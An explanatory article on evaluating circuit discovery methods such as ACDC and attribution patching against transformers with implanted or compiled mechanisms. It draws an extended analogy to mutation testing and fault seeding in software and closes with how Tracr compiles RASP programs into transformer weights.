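# Benchmarking circuit discovery on networks with implanted mechanisms

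## Why does circuit discovery need networks whose mechanism is known?

A circuit discovery method takes a neural network and a task and returns a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly performs the task. Such methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms trained networks run. Most work on circuit discovery concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Circuits are hard to check because training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, without anyone specifying the algorithm, so for an ordinary network the true mechanism is unknown. One remedy is to test the methods on networks whose makers deliberately implanted a mechanism, much as software engineers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them.

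### The network as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, more than any other model. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Attention heads and MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) read this stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks transform the vector at a single position. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities.

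Since components only add to the stream, each component's input is the sum of the outputs of everything upstream of it, so the network can naturally be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, along with the input and the final output. An edge runs from node *u* to node *v* when *u*'s output is part of *v*'s input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. There are so many because every node connects to every later one, and because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

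A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, some use this to steer attention away from "John", and some copy the remaining name to the output.

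A task needs a set of such prompts and a number that measures success. For IOI, the number is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Most methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt that keeps its form but removes or changes the cue for the answer. For IOI, that can be the same sentence with unrelated names.

### Ablation and faithfulness

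To find out whether a component of the network matters for a task, researchers ablate it. They run the network, overwrite the component's activation (the vector it outputs) with something uninformative, and look at how the final output changes. Zero ablation overwrites the activation with zeros. This is simple but crude, since later components may rely on the activation's usual size as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of sentences, in their case sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging keeps what the sentences have in common and removes what varies between them. Resampling uses the component's activation on one other real input, normally the corrupted partner. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery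 for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, following an argument that zeros and averages both push a network into states it would never reach on real text.

The choice of ablation affects which behavior the circuit has to account for. Under mean ablation in the IOI task, the rest of the network still supplies the information that some name should come next, because that information is constant across the reference sentences. The circuit can therefore leave out the components that compute it. Zero ablation removes that information, so a circuit that performs the whole task has to include those components.

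Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when everything *outside* the circuit is gone. Hanna and colleagues spell out the procedure for edges. They run the network on a clean prompt, but set the input of each node *v* to

$$\sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, a_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, a'_u \,\right]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $a_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run, and $a'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. They then put the result on a common scale:

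$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here *m* is the task score of the network with only the circuit intact, *b* is the score of the whole network on clean prompts, and *b′* is its score on corrupted ones. Suppose the whole network has a logit difference of 4 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 then has a faithfulness of (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that lower the task score can score higher than the whole network.

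### Four ways of searching

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, is the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output towards the input. At each node it tries deleting the incoming edges one at a time, resampling the activation along each, and asks how much further the output drifts from that of the intact network. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they part. With *G* for the full network, *H* for what is left so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ for *H* without the edge, the edge goes for good if

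$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The user chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC has to run the network once for every candidate edge, which makes it slow on large networks. Its result can also depend on the order in which it visits the edges.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of that cost by estimating all the ablation effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the loss *L* (the task score with its sign flipped, say) as if it were a straight line in each activation. The score of an edge from *u* to *v* is then the change in activation times the gradient:

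$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt *x*. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge, and the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores become the circuit. The straight line is often a poor fit. On a task about completing Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects of patching and found only a weak relation, with an R² of 0.27.

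EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is the repair that Hanna and colleagues proposed for one cause of the poor fit. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean activation, its gradient there is zero and EAP gives the edge no weight, even when swapping in the corrupted activation would change the output a lot. EAP-IG averages the gradient over *m* points on the line between the embedded corrupted prompt *x′* and the embedded clean prompt *x*:

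$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With *m* = 1, this method is plain EAP. The experiments used *m* = 5, so the extra computation is modest. The method can also use KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP cannot, because the intact network's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where all its gradients are zero.

Subnetwork probing learns the circuit by gradient descent. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, devised it to find out what linguistic information the language model BERT holds. Each weight, or group of weights, gets a mask value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the parameters θ behind the mask while the network itself stays fixed, so as to minimise

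$$\bar{\ell}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta)$$

The first term is the masked network's average loss over the task's examples. In the second, *R* is the expected share of nonzero mask entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large subnetworks. Conmy and colleagues adapted this method to find circuits. They mask the outputs of components, use KL divergence as the loss, and let the mask interpolate each activation between its clean and corrupted values. At the end, they round every mask entry to 0 or 1. The result is a set of nodes, and the circuit includes all edges between them.

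### Grading against circuits that people found

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC found the right edges mainly on behaviours whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. They counted an edge as correct only if it was in the published circuit.

Their main example was the Greater-Than task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 Small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701. Hanna and colleagues patched one component after another and traced the behaviour to the MLP blocks of the last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) and seven attention heads that pass the start year to them. This circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance when the rest of the network ran on corrupted prompts. ACDC selected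 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier work had found.

That result is impressive, but it is less clear what it shows. The published circuit was a diagram of groups of components, which Conmy and colleagues had to translate into a list of edges. They connected the MLP blocks within a group to one another but left the heads within a group unconnected. The published circuit also implied a connection from every earlier layer to the queries of the middle-layer heads. These connections would have made up more than half of all the edges, so as a compromise they included only the ones from early MLP blocks. ACDC's 68 edges are about a quarter of the resulting 262, and we cannot tell from the comparison whether the other 194 are parts of the circuit that ACDC missed or unnecessary edges in the reference.

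The researchers who found these circuits acknowledged gaps in them. Hanna and colleagues left part of the route from the input tokens out of their main Greater-Than circuit because they were interested in the MLP blocks. The IOI circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues noted that the network fails the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are knocked out, and left the role of the MLP blocks to future work. They also tested whether the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task (completeness) and nothing superfluous (minimality), and reported that it fails the hardest of their tests.

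When a method disagrees with a circuit that researchers found by hand, either one may be wrong. With a low threshold on IOI, ACDC reported several heads that are not in the published circuit, including 9.2 and 11.11 (layer, then head number). These count as errors when ACDC is scored against that circuit, but they could equally be heads that the researchers overlooked. On the documentation-string task, ACDC was right in two places where the hand-found circuit, from a small four-layer transformer, was wrong. It reported head 1.0, which was missing from the main version of the circuit and which the circuit's discoverers later added because it improved performance. It also left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which turned out to be irrelevant on the prompts in question.

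Conmy and colleagues say that their ground truth "is not 100% reliable". Syed and colleagues, who graded EAP in the same way, add that this kind of grading is impossible for any behaviour that people do not yet understand. Those are the behaviours for which one would want an automatic method.

### Grading by faithfulness

Faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, can be measured without a reference circuit. A faithful circuit must contain enough machinery to do the task, and an unfaithful one is certainly missing something. Faithfulness is therefore a good test for ruling circuits out, but so many circuits pass that it can't identify the network's mechanism.

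The whole network is perfectly faithful to itself, and so is any circuit that adds idle edges to a sufficient set. Size limits help rule out these oversized circuits, but not circuits that omit part of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over copying the name in the IOI task only when the usual heads are disabled. A circuit without them can be entirely faithful and still give wrong predictions about the effects of further damage to the network. A search for circuits that score well on the task also favors dropping heads that push against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits may achieve a given level of faithfulness, whereas one that is both faithful and complete should be nearly unique. They wanted to show that EAP-IG's circuits are complete but found no practical way to test this.

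Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrate this more cleanly in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2, handles in different ways: adding numbers, and recalling which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. They then ran EAP-IG on an even mixture of the two tasks' prompts. It returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as each specialised circuit on its own task. Of its edges, 15% came from the addition circuit alone, 55% from the box circuit alone and 28% from both. This circuit is arguably correct as a list of the parts used for those prompts, but it would be a mistake to read it as a single mechanism, and the mistake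 can't be detected from the faithfulness score. Rai and colleagues also found signs that the same thing happens within single tasks. Of 136 pairs of variants of the same task, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant.

More worryingly, a search may find a circuit where there is none. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by scrambling the weights of a small transformer so that it could no longer do its task, then using each method to search for a subgraph whose outputs matched those of the original network. All the methods came much closer on the intact network, but subnetwork probing still had some success on the scrambled one, clearly with zero ablation and less so with resampling. An optimiser with enough freedom to choose what to delete can therefore partly create a behaviour from components that never produced it.

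Scores also depend on the type of ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. Overlap with hand-found circuits and faithfulness can also give conflicting results. EAP had looked strong when judged by overlap. When Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness instead, its circuits for IOI levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from true patching scores quickly passed 0.8. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Measuring faithfulness revealed a real weakness in EAP but could not show which edges were correct.

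### Knowing the answer in advance

Circuit discovery needs test cases where the correct circuit is not in dispute. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) state in *INTERPBENCH* that any procedure for checking circuits must be tested on whether it tells true circuits from false ones in practice, which requires some true circuits. They therefore created a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from across the field, list two ways to make such networks. One can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, or train a network under constraints that force it to use a mechanism chosen beforehand.

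Conmy and colleagues show why it helps to know the mechanism, using a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. An MLP block computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* are the heads' outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is an OR gate, because the result is 1 if either head outputs 1. Both heads feed the gate, so both belong in the circuit. When ACDC removes the edge from one head, the output doesn't change, since the other head is enough. ACDC therefore deletes that edge and keeps the other, which is now necessary. The circuit it returns reproduces the network's output exactly but lacks half of the gate's inputs. If the network had come from ordinary training, that exact match would have given researchers no reason to look for the second head.

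## How does mutation testing work, and how does it map onto circuit discovery?

Software testers face a similar difficulty. A test suite is a set of inputs to a program, each paired with the output the program should give. A good suite exposes the program's faults, but nobody has a list of the faults in a real program, so nobody can count how many a suite would catch. The usual substitute is mutation testing, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) explain in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* Testers make many copies of the program, put one small artificial fault into each, and count how many copies the suite distinguishes from the original. In *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman (2011) trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971.

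### Three mutants of a small function

This code, an example from *Lecture 2* of a university course on software engineering, returns the smaller of two whole numbers:

```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

A mutation operator is a rule for changing program text, such as "replace one comparison with another" or "delete a statement". Each resulting faulty copy of the program is called a mutant. The table shows the output of the original program and three mutants on three inputs.

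| Version | min(2, 1) | min(1, 2) | min(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| `<` replaced with `>` | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| `if` statement deleted, so always returns b | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| `<` replaced with `<=` | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Testers first check that the original program passes every test, and fix it if it doesn't. Then they run the same tests on each mutant. If a mutant's output differs from the original's on at least one test, the suite has detected, or "killed", the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.

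A suite consisting only of min(2, 1) would detect the first mutant but not the second. The tester can see from the surviving mutant that the suite lacks an input with the smaller number first, and can fix this by adding min(1, 2). Adding min(5, 5) would not help, because all the versions return the same answer for it. Running min(1, 2) without checking the answer would not help either, even though the suite would then execute every line of the code. Mutation testing is therefore stricter than measuring which lines the tests execute.

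The third mutant survives whatever the tester adds. It takes a different path from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then it returns a instead of b, which is the same number. This is an equivalent mutant: its text differs from the original's but its behaviour does not. Since no test can detect it, it shouldn't count against the suite. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, accordingly define the mutation score as

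$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{D}{M - E}$$

where *D* is the number of detected mutants, *M* the number of all mutants and *E* the number of equivalent ones. The suite with only min(2, 1) scores 1/(3 − 1), or 0.5, and adding min(1, 2) raises the score to 1. If the equivalent mutant stayed in the count, no suite could score above 2/3.

Finding *E* is tedious. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always give the same output, so people have to check the surviving mutants by hand, and they can mistake equivalent mutants for non-equivalent ones or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which 8.8% of mutants were equivalent on average.

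Even tiny programs have many mutants. Offutt (1994), in *A Practical System for Mutation Testing*, counts 44 for a Fortran version of this function, using the 22 operators of the Mothra testing system. Some mutants are more informative than others. Deleting the last line of the Java function, for example, gives a program that will not compile. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter by Pezzè and Young, warns against mutants that fail almost every test, because they are poor models of the faults that testers want to find. By that standard the first mutant in the table is not a good one, since it computes the maximum and so is wrong for every pair of unequal numbers.

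A mutation score measures the quality of the tests, not the program, as Offutt and Untch (2000) stress in *Mutation 2000*. Testers find real faults when they write a test to catch a surviving mutant and the original program fails it. This happened to Pezzè and Young while they were writing their chapter. They made four mutants of a short program that converts line endings between operating systems, and expected a file with mixed line endings to expose one of them. It did not, because the original program failed on that file in the same way. One of the two researchers had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

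### The two founding assumptions

A test suite that detects every mutant can catch small artificial faults, but concluding that it would also catch real faults requires two assumptions. Jia and Harman trace both to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so a real fault is usually a small departure from the correct text. The coupling effect is the claim that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program are sensitive enough to detect more complex faults.

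Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) set out the logic in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let *P* be the program, *f* the function it is supposed to compute, and Φ the set of all programs close to *P*, including *P* itself. By the competent programmer hypothesis, some program *Q* in Φ computes *f*. Suppose *P* passes a set of tests *D*, and *D* distinguishes *P* from every program in Φ that behaves differently from it. *P* and *Q* both give the right answer on every test in *D*, so *D* does not distinguish them. *Q* must therefore behave exactly like *P*, which means *P* is correct.

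Φ is far too large to check, so testers rely on the coupling effect to replace it with a much smaller set μ, the mutants. If the coupling effect holds, tests that distinguish *P* from every non-equivalent mutant in μ also distinguish *P* from everything else in Φ that behaves differently.

Budd and colleagues proved this for decision tables, which are simple programs that match combinations of conditions to actions. Their proof requires each rule in the table to have a distinct set of actions. They also give two tables that break this requirement and behave differently, yet give the same results on a set of tests that detects all the mutants of one of them. The argument for ordinary programs is less formal. Pezzè and Young point out that a complex change to a program amounts to several small changes, so a test that reveals one of the small changes should also reveal the complex one, unless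 the other small changes mask the effect. Later studies of real bugs examined how often real faults behave this way.

Evidence on the competent programmer hypothesis is mixed. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) cites two early studies of single projects, one of which classed about 20% of the faults as simple and the other about 85%. Stein and colleagues took 397 real bugs from five Java projects and tried to turn the corrected code back into the faulty code through chains of mutations. They concluded that programmers seem to write nearly correct code, but that the usual mutation operators cannot reliably reproduce their bugs, mainly because the operators cannot add new method calls and blocks of code.

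### Estimating how many faults remain

Fault seeding, an older practice than mutation testing, aims instead to estimate how many faults a program contains. A 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the idea to internal memoranda by H. D. Mills and traces the method to wildlife biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by marking some of its members. Seeding plants faults in the code itself without the testers' knowledge, whereas mutation testing makes separate copies with exactly one fault each (Cameron, 2013, *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*). Seeding therefore carries the risk that someone forgets to remove the faults.

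Suppose that someone plants *S* faults, and that the testers find *s* of them along with *n* real ones. If real faults are exactly as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found the same share of each, so *n*/*N* = *s*/*S*, where *N* is the number of real faults that the program had at the start. This gives

$$N = \frac{nS}{s}$$

Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real faults in the same period. The estimated total number of real faults, *N*, is then 6 × 20/15 = 8, so two should remain undiscovered.

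This estimate depends heavily on real and planted faults being equally easy to find. If real faults are only half as easy to find, the testers have found 37.5% of them instead of 75%. The true number is then 6/0.375, or 16, and 10 faults remain instead of 2. The testers could not detect this error from the three observed numbers.

Pezzè and Young compare mutation testing to counting the trout in a lake by marking and recapturing chub, another kind of fish. The calculation works for chub, but it works for trout only if they are equally easy to catch, or if someone knows how much harder they are to catch. A biologist could repeat the exercise with marked trout, but testers can't do the same with real faults, because they can't forget a fault once they have found it.

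Zhu and colleagues say that planted faults are generally much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low. They present mutation testing as an attempt to plant faults more systematically. They also note that if testers find only a small share of the planted faults, the testing must be poor. Finding all of them doesn't show that the testing is good, since the planted faults may have been easy to find.

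Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are small. In an example from the Polytechnic report, a program has 80 real faults and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in all. If 5 of these are planted, the method correctly estimates 80 real faults. If 4 are planted, the estimate rises to 105, and if 6 are, it falls to about 63.

### From planted faults to implanted circuits

Benchmarks with implanted circuits apply the same idea to circuit discovery. Researchers put a circuit in a known place in a network, run the discovery method they want to evaluate, and measure how much of the circuit it finds.

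| Software testing | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|
| Seeded fault | Implanted circuit |
| Test suite | Discovery method |
| Detected mutant | Part of the implanted circuit that the method reports |
| Mutation score | Recall |
| Equivalent mutant | Implanted part that never affects the output |
| Coupling effect | Assumption that methods which find implanted circuits also find learned ones |

In mutation testing, each mutant has one fault, which a test suite either detects or misses, and the score is an average over many mutants. An implanted circuit has many parts, and a discovery method usually finds some of them, so a single network can give a recall between 0 and 1. A method that reports 15 of 20 implanted edges has a recall of 0.75, just as testers who find 15 of 20 planted faults have a detection rate of 75%.

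A discovery method is more like a fault localisation tool than a test suite. A test suite can only show that something is wrong somewhere in the program, whereas a fault localisation tool tries to identify the faulty piece of code behind a failure. Similarly, a discovery method has to point to particular places in the network. Just and colleagues mention that mutants are also used to grade fault localisation tools. Since the person who made the mutant knows which piece of code changed, anyone can check whether the tool picked the right one.

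Success is also harder to define for circuits. Two program outputs are either the same or different, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that a discovered circuit depends on how researchers draw the graph, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness. Benchmark designers can settle some of this beforehand by specifying the implanted circuit in the same units that the methods return.

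### False reports and redundant parts

A mutation score measures only the share of mutants that a test suite detects. It needs no penalty for false alarms, because the original program has to pass the suite before anyone runs the suite on the mutants. A suite that rejected every program would fail that check.

Circuit discovery has no comparable safeguard. A method that returns the whole network has perfect recall, so its false reports have to count against it. Implanted circuits, unlike mutants, can provide known wrong answers. If the network uses only the implanted circuit for the task, every part outside that circuit is a wrong answer, and researchers can calculate a false-discovery rate alongside recall. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the extra heads that ACDC reported for the IOI task could have been either errors or discoveries. Researchers do need to check that the network uses only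 the implanted circuit. The maker of a mutant can be sure that the fault is in the code, but a network trained to use a certain circuit may also have learned to do part of the task elsewhere.

False reports also prevent researchers from applying the seeding formula directly to circuits. Suppose a method with a recall of 0.75 on implanted circuits reports 60 edges for some task in an ordinary network. The formula gives an estimate of 60/0.75, or 80 edges, for the true circuit. But if a third of the reported edges are wrong, only 40 are real, and the estimate drops to about 53. Testers avoid this problem because they can confirm that each reported fault is real. Researchers have no equally direct way to check an edge in an ordinary network, so *n* is uncertain even if learned circuits are as easy to find as implanted ones.

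Equivalent mutants need different treatment as well. If an implanted part never affects the output on the task, methods that look for effects on the output cannot find it, so it seems fair to leave it out of the score. But a part can seem to have no effect only because another part backs it up. In Conmy and colleagues' OR gate, either head is enough, so deleting one head's edge alone produces an equivalent mutant. A benchmark that excluded both edges for that reason would drop the gate's inputs from the circuit and would not penalize ACDC for the mistake the example was meant to expose. Pezzè and Young name this kind of masking as the exception to the coupling effect, and it may be common in networks with backup components, such as GPT-2 Small.

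### Scores from a different network

The most serious difference is that testers score their tests on mutants of the program they want to check, while researchers usually score a circuit discovery method on a different network from the language model they want to interpret, often a much smaller one. Each mutant differs from the original program by one small change, so a mutant that survives the tests points to a test the original needs. If a discovery method misses an edge in the other network, researchers learn about a weakness of the method, but not which edges it has missed in the language model.

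Benchmark makers cannot easily avoid this by altering the language model the way testers alter a program. A fault is local, so a tester can put one into a program without understanding the rest of the code and still know exactly where it is. A circuit includes everything the network uses for a task, so changing a few weights in GPT-2 Small would not produce a complete list of the parts behind a behaviour. To have that list, the makers must control how the network does the whole task, and the simplest way is to build or train a separate network. Planting a new mechanism inside an existing language model would narrow the gap, but the benchmark would still grade the circuit discovery method on that mechanism and not on the ones the model had learned by itself.

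Circuit benchmarks therefore need stronger assumptions than mutation testing does. A tester assumes that a test suite that catches artificial faults in a program will also catch real faults in the same program. A researcher who relies on an implanted-circuit score assumes that the method will also succeed on a different kind of circuit in a different network.

The competent programmer hypothesis gives little reason to expect implanted mechanisms to resemble learned ones. It is plausible for software because a programmer was trying to write a particular program and probably came close, so small changes to the text are a reasonable guess at what went wrong. Training does not have a particular mechanism as its target, and the mechanism it produces need not resemble one that a person would think to implant. The coupling effect has a more natural counterpart, since a large learned circuit might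 consist of simple pieces like those in the benchmarks, and a method that misses the pieces on their own would probably miss them in combination. Finding the pieces on their own is weaker evidence that a method would find them in a large network, where other components may mask them.

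## How can a program be compiled into a transformer?

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write the mechanism as a program and calculate weights that carry it out, without any training. This requires a programming language limited to what transformers can do, and a compiler that turns its programs into weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), in *Thinking Like Transformers*. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind released a compiler for it in *Tracr*.

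### A language for transformers

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each input token. Two variables come with the input. `tokens` holds the tokens, and `indices` holds their positions, counted from 0. For the input "hello", `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

An elementwise operation calculates a new value at each position from the values at that same position. For example, `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. These operations correspond to MLP blocks, which also work on one position at a time.

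Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares two sequences, the keys and the queries, and returns a table of ones and zeros. Each row corresponds to a query position, and its ones mark the key positions that satisfy some condition. `aggregate` then averages a third sequence over the marked positions. If a row marks the first two positions and the third sequence is 10, 20, 30, the result for that row is 15.

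RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programmers therefore often need a different algorithm from the one they would write in Python.

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position, it calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
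frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is elementwise and marks each "x" with a 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. For the four tokens "xacx", this gives the table

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The third line averages `is_x`, which is 1, 0, 0, 1, over the marked positions in each row. The output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

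Weiss and colleagues used such programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. To get a network, they trained a transformer of that size to match the program's outputs and attention patterns. Tracr writes the weights directly, without training.

### From program to weights

Tracr first represents the program as a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows from the variables it uses. It then lists the values each variable can take. These lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite. With at most three tokens, for instance, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.

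The lists matter because of how Tracr stores variables in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of its current value and 0 in the others (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the magnitude along that direction. No two variables share a direction, and each keeps its own through the whole network, including the layers that do not use it. The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

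Each elementwise function becomes an MLP block. If its input and output are categorical, the block is a lookup table. If they are numerical, the first layer of the block sorts the input into narrow ranges and the second returns an output for each range. The block for `is_x` reads the token directions and writes a 1 to the `is_x` direction wherever the token is "x".

The `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head. Any attention head gives each query position *i* a score $s_{ij}$ for each key position *j*, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

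$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Tracr sets the query and key weights so that the score is 100 for the pairs the selector marks and 0 for the rest. The attention weight on an unmarked position is then $e^{-100}$ (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) times that on a marked one, so *n* marked positions get almost exactly 1/*n* each. The value weights copy the average of `is_x` into the `frac_prevs` direction. At the last position of "xacx", the head puts an attention weight of 1/4 on each token and writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 1/2.

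Sometimes a selector marks no positions, but attention weights must still sum to 1. Tracr therefore requires a special token at the start of every input and gives it an intermediate score, such as 50. This token gets almost no weight if the selector marks any other position, and almost all the weight if it marks none.

The last step is ordering the pieces. The head uses `is_x`, so it has to come after the MLP block that computes `is_x`. Tracr's networks alternate between attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this one has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

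| Variable | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after attention 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr cannot compile every RASP program. RASP lets programmers join selectors with "and", "or" and "not", but a single head generally cannot compute the "or" of two selectors that use different variables. Adding their scores gives 2 to positions that both selectors mark and 1 to positions that only one marks. The scaling that suppresses unmarked positions then also suppresses those with a score of 1. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of scores works either, apart from some special cases. Programmers can avoid the problem by first combining the two variables into one, which requires a direction for every possible pair of values. Even with this restriction, the team compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper,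 including sorting and checking whether brackets balance.

### The known circuit

The compiled network's computation looks like this:

```
tokens -----> MLP 1 --is_x--> value \
positions ------------------> query  > Attention 2 --frac_prevs--> output
positions ------------------> key   /

Outside the circuit: Attention 1, MLP 2
```

The network can be drawn as a graph with each layer as a single node. It has six nodes: the input, the four layers and the output. Every node connects to every later one, which makes 15 edges. Four of these edges form the circuit: input to MLP 1, input to attention 2, MLP 1 to attention 2, and attention 2 to output. The other 11 either connect to one of the two idle layers or skip a step of the computation.

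Conmy and colleagues used the same network as one of their test cases for ACDC. They split the head into separate query, key and value nodes and counted ten edges in the circuit on this finer graph. The number of edges for the same mechanism could therefore differ between benchmarks.

Conmy and colleagues also found that the usual way of corrupting a prompt hides part of this circuit. Their corrupted prompts shuffled the original tokens but left the position encodings unchanged, so the head's query and key were the same on both prompts. Swapping in the corrupted values therefore had no effect, and ACDC discarded those edges. They had to randomise the position encodings as well before ACDC could find the parts that depend only on position. These edges resemble a mutant in mutation testing that survives because the test suite lacks the right input. Such a gap is easy to spot when the circuit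 is already known.

### Compression and superposition

Giving every value its own direction makes a compiled network easy to read, but trained networks probably do not work this way. Researchers have found evidence that trained networks use superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks use superposition too.

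They chose a smaller number of dimensions *d* and added one matrix, *W*, that translates between the original residual stream and a *d*-dimensional one. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through *W* and reads from it through the transpose of *W*. They froze all the other weights and trained *W* to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(W, x) + \sum_i \left(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

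The first term is the error in the final output. In the second, $h_i$ and $\hat{h}_{W,i}$ are the outputs of layer *i* in the original and compressed networks, so the sum penalises the compressed network when its layer outputs differ from the original's, even if its final output is correct.

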